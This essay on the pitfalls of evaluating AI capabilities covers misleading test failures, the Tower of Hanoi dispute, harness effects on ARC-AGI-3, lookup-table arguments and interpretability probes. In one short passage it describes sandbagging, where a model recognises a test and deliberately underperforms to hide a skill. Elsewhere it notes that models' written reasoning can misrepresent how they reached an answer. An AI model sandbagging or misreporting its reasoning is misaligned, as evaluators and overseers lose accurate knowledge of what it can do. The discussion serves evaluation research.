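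A model that passed could not have remembered the answer, because its training text does not mention velm files. It could still have used a general rule that people don't know the contents of a message they could not read. It is uncertain whether apes have any such rule, but a model has very likely learned it from text and could apply it to Ana. The model might also recognise the design from the published goggles test, but it could not learn from that whether velm files are readable.

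## When failing a test does not show that an ability is missing

Dogs easily find a ball that they have just seen someone put under a cushion. Researchers use the invisible displacement task to test whether dogs can also follow an object that moves while it is hidden. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog cannot see into, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Many dogs did not search in the right place, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses this task as an example of a misleading failure.

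Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that a moving container made dogs do worse even when they could see the reward being moved. Dogs whose only difficulty was following unseen movements should have had no trouble with this version, so the container itself was an obstacle. According to Voudouris and colleagues, the dogs had been tracking the container instead of the reward, and later studies using several other measures suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. Some dogs had passed the original task, but they may have used the position of the container or the experimenter as a cue instead of tracking the reward.

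Psychologists have had a similar dispute about babies. Jean Piaget argued that babies under about nine months do not know that a hidden object still exists, because they do not search for a toy under a cloth. Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that many later researchers think younger babies do know this, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements.

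### Numbers cut in awkward places

Voudouris and colleagues give a similar example from language models, which often make mistakes when adding large numbers. A model receives a number as tokens, which may group the digits in an unhelpful way. Suppose a model has to add 1234567 and 89012, and the software that produces the tokens cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits.

| Where the cutting starts | First number | Second number |
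|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123, 456, 7 | 890, 12 |
| From the right | 1, 234, 567 | 89, 012 |

Suppose a model has to add 1,234,567 and 89,012. Splitting the numbers into groups of three digits from the right makes the groups line up, so the model can add 567 and 012, then 234 and 89, and arrive at 1,323,579. Splitting them from the left makes the last groups 7 and 12, which cover different places, so the model also has to work out the place value of each digit.

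Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting numbers into tokens from the right can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. Since the sum is the same however the digits are split, this is good evidence that the original splitting caused many of the errors. It does not show that the model can add numbers of any length.

### Judging a sentence and predicting it

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They tested each model in two ways.

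One way was to ask the model which sentence was more grammatical and have it answer "1" or "2". They asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences, so a model that always preferred "1" would score 50%. The other way was to skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences:

P(sentence) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it. Both sentences begin with "Rachelle had bought that", so the factors for those words are the same in both. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to "chair" than to "chairs" as the continuation.

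Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models generally did better when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the question directly. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance when asked, so a tester who only asked would have missed what they could do. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions yet, which probably explains much of the difficulty.

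The gap between the two measures tended to be smaller in larger models, although the evidence was weak for grammar (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they tested one model at ten points during its training. On digit puzzles, the model could choose the right answer from a list before it could write the answer itself. The size or stage at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on the test.

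Comparing probabilities can also overstate a model's ability. "That chair" is much more common than "that chairs", so a model could pass this pair by remembering phrases. The grammar benchmark was public before the models' training ended, so they may have trained on it. Hu and Frank did not expect a leak to help one measure more than the other, but in the MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, a single leaked copy improved a model's predictions without raising its score. However, the grammar benchmark contains both sentences of each pair, so a leak should make both more probable.

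A comparison with people can also be unfair if only the people receive instructions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a 2022 study in which people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty". Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt in 2023, models did as well as people or better.

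### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore:

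M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, although the method is the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the list. Claude solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon solved none as more disks were added. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise to more complex problems.

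Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. One objection concerned a different puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a boat that holds three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the models had scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from their revised paper. But the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

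Lawsen also objected that long lists of moves would exceed the models' output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek-R1. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a model would write a list without errors if it had a 0.67% chance of an error on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Flawless lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
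| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the list of moves for fifteen disks would exceed the models' output limit, so failing to produce it is not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks is far below the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrote the whole list at every step of their reasoning, so that they would run out of space at six or seven disks, close to where they began to fail. Readers pointed out that models do not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation.

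Lawsen then suggested that the models had stopped early to avoid a very long answer, which is the reason one model gave in someone else's replication. This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. A model that had only cut its answer short would have made no wrong moves before stopping.

Small, steady errors are a better explanation for much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which is what an error rate of about 0.67% per move would produce. At that rate, it would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones, even if it knew the method perfectly. To test whether random sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks. This does not rule out steady errors, because a model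 can make mistakes without any randomness.

The error rate was not entirely steady. Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and in the river puzzle it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger river puzzles. If that explains the early mistake, the models depended on familiarity more than someone who understood the rules would.

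The researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models did no better. This is what we would expect if the models already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out, though the researchers treated it as a surprising weakness. Shojaee and colleagues found the same result with a less famous puzzle about swapping checkers, where the models are less likely to have already known the method.

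Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and they nearly always succeeded. There were only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have remembered it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could have found the method itself, and no evidence about whether it could carry out the moves.

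The original study still shows that these models could not reliably write out a few hundred simple steps, and that they failed a short puzzle that was probably less familiar. This matters to anyone who wants a model to follow a long procedure without tools. These failures do not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, and the study did not measure how often people make mistakes when writing out 255 moves.

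### One model with two scores

A more recent case involves memory. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test.

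The standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also kept its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
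| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, appeared on the same day. The adapter made far more difference than the reasoning setting, and the 99.9% run cost less.

OpenAI had already looked into this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra also found a large improvement.

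Astra's 99.9% score with the adapter is better evidence of whether it can learn such games than its score with the standard harness. The adapter contained no information about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. The human players also remembered their thinking from one move to the next, while the standard harness required Astra to play without that memory.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future model with human-level general intelligence should succeed with it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra's score with the standard harness, 62.7%, is the fairer one to compare with other models' standard scores, and it is still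 a very large improvement on Sol's.

Some harnesses add more than memory. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run code, and it used programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. Its success depended on tools that the human players did not have, but Astra wrote the programs itself. If the harness's developers had supplied a maze solver, a high score would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness and 30.16% without it. Interpreting that claim requires knowing exactly what the harness supplied.

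### Bringing out an ability or creating it

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can already do. Letting GPT-4 run code for the altered letter puzzles was one example. If testers have made little effort at elicitation, a failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

Further training is the hardest method to interpret because it can teach the ability as well as reveal it. Suppose a model fails a Finnish translation test because it comments on the text instead of translating it. After testers train it on 50 short translations, it translates thousands of words that were not in them. It must have learned those words earlier, since 50 short examples could not have taught them. With a million translations, the model could have learned Finnish from the further training.

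The number of examples does not show whether the model already had the ability, because some things can be learned from very few. Singh's models, for instance, learned arbitrary links between keys and values during fine-tuning. The test after training should therefore require knowledge that the new examples did not contain. Testers can also give the same 50 examples to a model that has never seen Finnish. If it improves as much as the original model, both probably learned what the test requires from the training.

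A model might also recognise that it is being tested and give worse answers than it could, which people often call sandbagging. This could happen if its training had rewarded it for hiding a dangerous skill. Better instructions might not help, since the model could ignore them. Testers can compare its answers to test-like questions with its answers to similar questions in ordinary work, but a model that recognised both as tests would do equally badly on each. Training the model on correct answers might reveal the skill, provided testers can rule out that this training taught it.

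### Applying human standards to models

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers make two opposite mistakes when they judge models by human standards. In what they call *auxiliary oversight*, researchers treat a failure as proof that an ability is missing and ignore other possible causes. In *mechanistic chauvinism*, they dismiss a success because the model did not use a human method.

A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested, and researchers may overlook three kinds of cause. First, the task may make demands unrelated to that ability. Second, the model may have too little computation for the problem. One experimental model could repeat its internal processing a varying number of times before answering. It read a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few rounds of processing, it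 favoured "jars" as the missing word, but with more rounds it correctly favoured "glow sticks", without having learned anything in between. Third, other processes in the model may interfere with the ability. For example, a network may have learned a general method for a kind of addition while memorised answers still disrupt it.

Mechanistic chauvinism is the mistake of denying that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from a person. One example from the literature is a model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method. If the method works for new numbers of any size, the model can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that only looks up memorised sums cannot. An unusual method is therefore a reason to test how widely it works, not to reject the model's success.

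*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's criticism of double standards in animal research to grammar tests, where researchers may excuse people's mistakes as lapses in performance but treat a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks competence.

Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Experiments can establish that a demand lowers the score, but whether it is separate depends on how researchers define the ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, writing out 255 moves without a mistake is auxiliary if "reasoning" means finding the method, but it is the ability being tested if "reasoning" means carrying out long procedures reliably, as Shojaee and colleagues partly intended. The two sides could have avoided some of their dispute by agreeing on a definition of reasoning before arguing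 about the results.

### Making an excuse testable

Someone who is sure that a model has an ability can always find an excuse for a failure, as Clever Hans's admirers did. An excuse is useful only if it predicts a result that would not occur if the ability were missing. If an output limit caused the failures, as Lawsen proposed, models should have succeeded with up to 12 disks. They did not, so the limit cannot explain the failures with 12 or fewer disks.

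An experimenter could also test Lawsen's other suggestion, that models stop early to avoid long answers, by asking for the moves 50 at a time. If the models were only avoiding long answers, they should now finish the puzzle. If they instead make a mistake on about one move in 150, they should fail about as often as before.

Experimenters can also add the suspected obstacle to a task that the subject normally passes. Müller and colleagues did something close to this when they used a moving container in a task where dogs could see the reward move. If the obstacle had made no difference there, it would have been a weak explanation for failures on other tasks.

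However, removing an obstacle may also help subjects that lack the ability. Suppose a tester adds a detailed hint to a test that is hard to understand. The table gives invented pass rates with and without the hint.

| Test | Passes with the ability | Passes without the ability | How much a pass favours the ability | How much a failure counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
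| Detailed hint | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Adding a hint to a test makes a failure more informative, because few subjects with the ability would still fail. But a pass becomes much less informative, because subjects without the ability can use the hint to pass. A tester who uses the hinted version to argue that an earlier failure was misleading should therefore also give it to subjects known to lack the ability. If most of them pass too, a pass with the hint is little evidence that the earlier failure was misleading.

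## Why the same answers can come from different processes

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine with no intelligence that could respond sensibly in any conversation.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argued against the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first made the idea as strong as he could. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, so a lucky pass is not enough, and someone who could reply sensibly but refuses to still counts as intelligent.

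He then imagined programmers with unlimited time who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. They could write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the three lines so far, and so on.

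This machine would pass any test of up to an hour, and a longer list would cover a longer test. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games would be brilliant, but they wouldn't be evidence that he can play chess.

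Block argues that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, are not intelligent however good the replies are. He does not conclude that only human processes are intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work differently from ours, and says it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) doubts that a lookup table obviously lacks thoughts. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Another program could automatically convert it into a table with the same replies, without anyone having to write them. Anyone who credits the original program with thoughts then needs a reason to deny them to the table. Block's best answer is probably that the table only repeats the original program's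 replies, as the chess player repeats the grandmasters' moves.

### Why no such table could exist

Block gave a rough count of the conversations. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The table could be smaller if it held just one reply to each remark, because only the judge's 50 sentences would vary. That still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

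Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence by conversation, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to know whether a real machine could be looking everything up.

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation a machine could manage by looking up its replies in a table. If a conversation carries n bits of information, there are about 2ⁿ possible conversations, and the table needs an entry for each. Shieber allowed the machine 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, far more than physicists think the universe can hold. Since 2⁶⁶⁴ is about 10²⁰⁰, the table could cover conversations of up to about 664 bits. English carries about 5 bits per word, so the machine could manage roughly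 130 words, or 40 seconds of speech.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) later accounted for the time a reply stored far away takes to arrive, even at the speed of light. This lowered the limit to about 27 seconds, or 18 with a stricter estimate of how much information fits into a given space. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre would be able to keep up a conversation for less than 6 seconds.

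A smaller table could cover some of the possible conversations, so testers have to choose test conversations at random. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in only half of all possible conversations. The probability that it does so in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is about 1 in 3.5 million. Testers can therefore learn a lot about conversations they never try, although no number of successes is a logical proof.

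The same reasoning applies to narrower tests. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and a model could easily store all the answers. There are about 10⁴⁰ sums of two 20-digit numbers, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large training text. A model that gets randomly chosen 20-digit sums right must therefore have some method that works for sums it has never seen, though you cannot tell from its score which method it uses.

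### Matching the choices that people make

A model that has not memorised the answers may still reach them differently from people, as researchers also found with belief tests. A recent example is the dispute over Centaur, a language model that researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on over ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

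In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that good predictions are weak evidence for such a theory because other systems can make them too. They used an experiment in which people look for treasure. A person first chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. The person then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure.

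The researchers measured how well each system predicted people's choices by the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(choice)

T is the number of choices, and p is the probability the system assigned to the option the person chose. Lower values are better. The last column converts each value into an average probability.

| System | NLL | Average probability of the person's choice |
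|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Five other language models with a retrieved file | 0.54 to 0.58 | 56% to 58% |
| A psychological model made for this task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Two of the five, without current rewards in the file | 0.67 and 0.69 | 51% and 50% |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The five rival models, which include GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, came close to Centaur without training on the experiments. This suggests that Centaur's special training was not essential. It does not establish that a mindless process can match people, because the rivals are general language models, not simple programs that obviously lack the capacity in question.

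The retrieved file is a more serious problem because it listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the people in the experiment could not know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, those models' predictions became little better than guessing. The rivals had therefore relied on information that people did not have to match their choices. The researchers also estimated the rivals' probabilities by repeated sampling but took Centaur's directly from the model, so small differences between them mean little.

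Centaur's developers also used its internal states to predict brain activity, with correlations of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked other models to write out activity levels for 14 brain regions and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with human data. However, they had given the models an example of a typical pattern across the regions, which a model could copy. Copying a fixed pattern would not help in Centaur's test, which concerned how activity varied within each region. The high correlations are therefore a good reason to distrust Da Pelo and colleagues' own measure, but they hardly weaken the result for Centaur.

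The general point of LAPITHS still stands, because many processes can produce the same choices. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) recommend testing models on the comparisons that separate one psychological theory from another. A model could have a high average score and still fail these comparisons. They also recommend comparing several models to find out which features a model needs to behave like people.

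### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also look inside a network to find out how it reaches an answer. Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and found two main routes working in parallel when the model added 36 and 59.

- One route estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Suppose this narrows the sum to between 88 and 97.
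- The other route dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- Only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The last-digit route works like a small lookup table with one entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits. Schoolchildren learn the same sums by heart. This table and a rough estimate are enough for all 8,100 two-digit sums, including any that the model has never seen. The process therefore differs from both Block's complete table and the method taught at school.

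Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in several open-weight models, which they described as using a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons (small units in the network) responded to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range. Each neuron made the answers that fitted its pattern more probable, and their combined effect usually favoured the correct answer, although no single neuron calculated it. When the researchers switched off the neurons relevant to a problem, accuracy on that problem fell.

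The method these models use affects how far their ability to add extends, but its unfamiliarity is not a reason to deny that they can add. Millière and Rathkopf call that kind of denial mechanistic chauvinism. A rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to add two 20-digit numbers, because they leave most of the digits in between undetermined. A model's success on two-digit sums is therefore weaker evidence that it can do long sums than the same success would be for a child who used the school method.

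### What a model says about its own method

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the standard textbook explanation, but the researchers had found no such steps inside the model. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add by whatever method made its predictions more accurate.

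A model would give the same explanation whether or not it carried the 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the explanation is almost no evidence of how the model added. It is evidence that the model can describe the school method. The same caution applies to the rules that models stated for the ConceptARC puzzles.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it can use those steps to produce the answer. But Shah and colleagues cite research in which such reasoning misrepresented what had determined the answer. A model may justify an answer it has already reached, or leave out a hint that led to it. People also often explain their own choices incorrectly, so researchers should check self-reports from both people and models.

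Testers can use a model's mistakes to check its explanation of how it adds, without looking inside the model. Forgetting to carry the 1 makes an answer ten too low, and can only happen in sums that require carrying. A poor estimate of the answer's size could make it ten too high or ten too low, even for a sum like 31 plus 42, which requires no carrying. If a model's explanation is that it carries the 1, but it often answers 83 to that sum, the explanation is probably wrong.

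### Predicting orbits without using forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the laws behind its data. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became extremely good at predicting where each planet would go next. The simulation used Newton's law of gravity:

F = G · m₁m₂/r²

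Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. But the network might have predicted the paths without using forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton published his law, and someone who recognised the ellipse could extend it to predict the rest of the path.

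The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network on a few examples of a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and then examined its predictions for other cases. A network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should need few examples, because it would only have to output something it was already using. The researchers call this method an inductive bias probe, which tests the patterns a network's predictions tend to follow when it has only a few examples.

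The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a physically meaningless formula rather than Newton's law, and the formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned to predict how orbits continue in ways that did not carry over to forces.

This probe is a kind of transfer test. Despite its name, it scores only what the network predicts after the extra training and does not look inside the network. It therefore shows how a behavioural test can separate two processes that the original task could not. The result comes from a fairly small network trained only on orbits, and a different network or kind of training might give a different result.

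### Finding information and showing that a network uses it

In research on the inner workings of networks, "probing" usually means training a small program, the probe, to read information from a network's internal activity. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never shown a board, but their best probes identified whether a square was empty or which player's disc was on it, with an error rate under 2%. Probes trained on an untrained network got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so the difference in accuracy came from what the network had learned.

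A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The network might encode a disc's colour as a by-product and choose its moves without relying on that encoding.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as having the other colour. The network then generally predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence of use than the probe's reading alone. Anthropic made a similar change in its model, replacing the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9", and the answers changed as expected from the arithmetic.

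An intervention can mislead researchers by putting a network into a state it would never reach on its own. The network's response may then show how it behaves when disrupted rather than how it normally works. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying the activity from another real input instead of inventing a pattern.

A network that uses some information for one task may not use it for others. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello by fine-tuning them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently learned more about which moves were legal than about the position of every disc.

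### Whether the process matters

Some philosophers hold that having a capacity is just being disposed to behave in the right ways in all the relevant circumstances. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a Martian or a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language with the same implicit knowledge of it as a person, whatever its mechanism. We judge each other in a similar way, crediting people with understanding without examining their brains. This view also doesn't require a system to work the way humans do. And if two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, it is hard to say what one could lack that the other has.

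Block's table is meant to answer that last point. If it gives sensible replies to everything but has no intelligence, then intelligence must take more than dispositions to reply sensibly. Anyone who agrees with Block that the table has no intelligence has a good reason to think that the process matters. Others can reply, as McDermott does, that our intuitions about such an enormous table are unreliable.

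For real systems, the two views differ less than this dispute suggests. Testers see only a small sample of what a model would do, and knowing the process helps them predict the rest. Someone who thinks that adding is just giving the right sums still has reason to care that a model relies on rough estimates, because this suggests where it will fail. As Shieber's calculation shows, a wide enough range of successes also rules out some processes without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

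Anyone who denies that a model has a capacity because of the process behind its answers has to say what that process is and why it is not enough. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss a language model as "just a next-token predictor" do not explain either. The phrase describes what developers trained the model to do, and training for a simple goal can produce a complicated system. They say the same reasoning would let us dismiss people as "next-child producers", because evolution favoured those who left more descendants. The phrase also leaves out the later stages of training.

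Hussain and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models think. They accept that evolution and next-token training differ in ways that could matter, and they do not object to research that identifies particular weaknesses, such as McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiment.

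## What evidence would justify attributing a capacity

A bar exam score can justify the claim that a model can pass the exam without justifying the claim that it understands the law. People who disagree about what a model can do often have different claims in mind, so it helps to agree on the exact claim before weighing the evidence.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) tried to define what it takes for a model to be able to do something. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so Kevin has to be right reliably. But a mistake in a badly lit room does not show that he lacks the skill. We might therefore say that Kevin has the ability if he is reliably right under some suitable conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most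 people who test models assume a definition like this.

Harding and Sharadin think that reliable success is not enough to show an ability. In their example, Kevin reliably picks out the forgeries in a test set of vases. He might have memorised which vases were forged, or he might be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would be reliably right without being able to detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do that task. A model that recites a memorised answer is not trying to do the task, so its success does not count.

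### What trying means for a model

Trying usually involves an intention, and Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that models have any. They say a model is trying to do a task if that best explains its output. To test this, they suggest changing the input. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and otherwise stay the same.

| Instruction to the model | Its answer to 23 + 34 | If 23 becomes 24 | If the tester rewords the question | Trying to add? |
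|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | Still 57 | Yes |
| Answer 57 whatever the question | 57 | Still 57 | Still 57 | No |
| Give a random number from 50 to 60 | 57, by luck | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | No |

Testers then discard the outputs that fail this check and calculate the model's success rate on the rest. This can hide real failures. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 sums right, and on the other 30 it gives different wrong answers when the wording changes. The testers would conclude that it was not trying on those 30 and report 70 successes out of 70. Harding and Sharadin want testers to fix the check in advance and to be cautious when few outputs remain. Reporting both figures, 70 of 100 and 70 of 70, would also help.

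They acknowledge other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers have few irrelevant changes to try. The check also can't distinguish between two processes that respond identically to every change, such as "genuine" understanding and a perfect imitation of it. And if developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech, we would probably say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

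The definition is still useful because it separates how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it does. Training on human preferences makes many models refuse harmful requests, but the right prompt can often get them to comply, so the training mainly changed how often they try. By contrast, asking a model to reason step by step helps it succeed at a task it was already trying to do.

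### Four claims of increasing strength

Most claims about what a model can do are versions of one of these four.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | It got 88% on this arithmetic test | The answers and the scoring rule |
| Reliable success | It gets at least 97% of 20-digit sums right without tools | Many new sums, chosen at random and given under those conditions |
| Functional capacity | It behaves as if it can add | Success on varied tasks, including controls that rival explanations would fail |
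| Capacity | It can add, and has the concept of addition | All of the above, plus evidence about the process that produces the answers |

As with the meerkats' teaching, "functional" leaves the mechanism open.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell criticises most studies of AI performance on benchmarks for reporting only accuracy. They do not check whether a model gives the same answer when asked again, or whether it still performs well after changes that would not affect people, and a claim of reliable success needs both checks. Most studies also do not check how the model reaches its answers, or whether it does well on other tests of the same ability, which a claim of functional capacity requires.

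People often infer directly from matching behaviour that a model has the human capacity. Da Pelo and colleagues call this the "ascription fallacy". They compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which fly by a different mechanism from birds and so do not explain how birds fly. But aeroplanes do fly, so the comparison also supports the view that a system can have a capacity through a different mechanism.

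### How often is reliably

People also disagree about how often a model must succeed at a task to count as capable of it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability as a probability of success above a chosen threshold, so that lucky guesses do not count. A model that has memorised the answer would also pass this threshold, although the paper treats passing as ensuring that the model has what it needs to solve the problem. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misread the answer.

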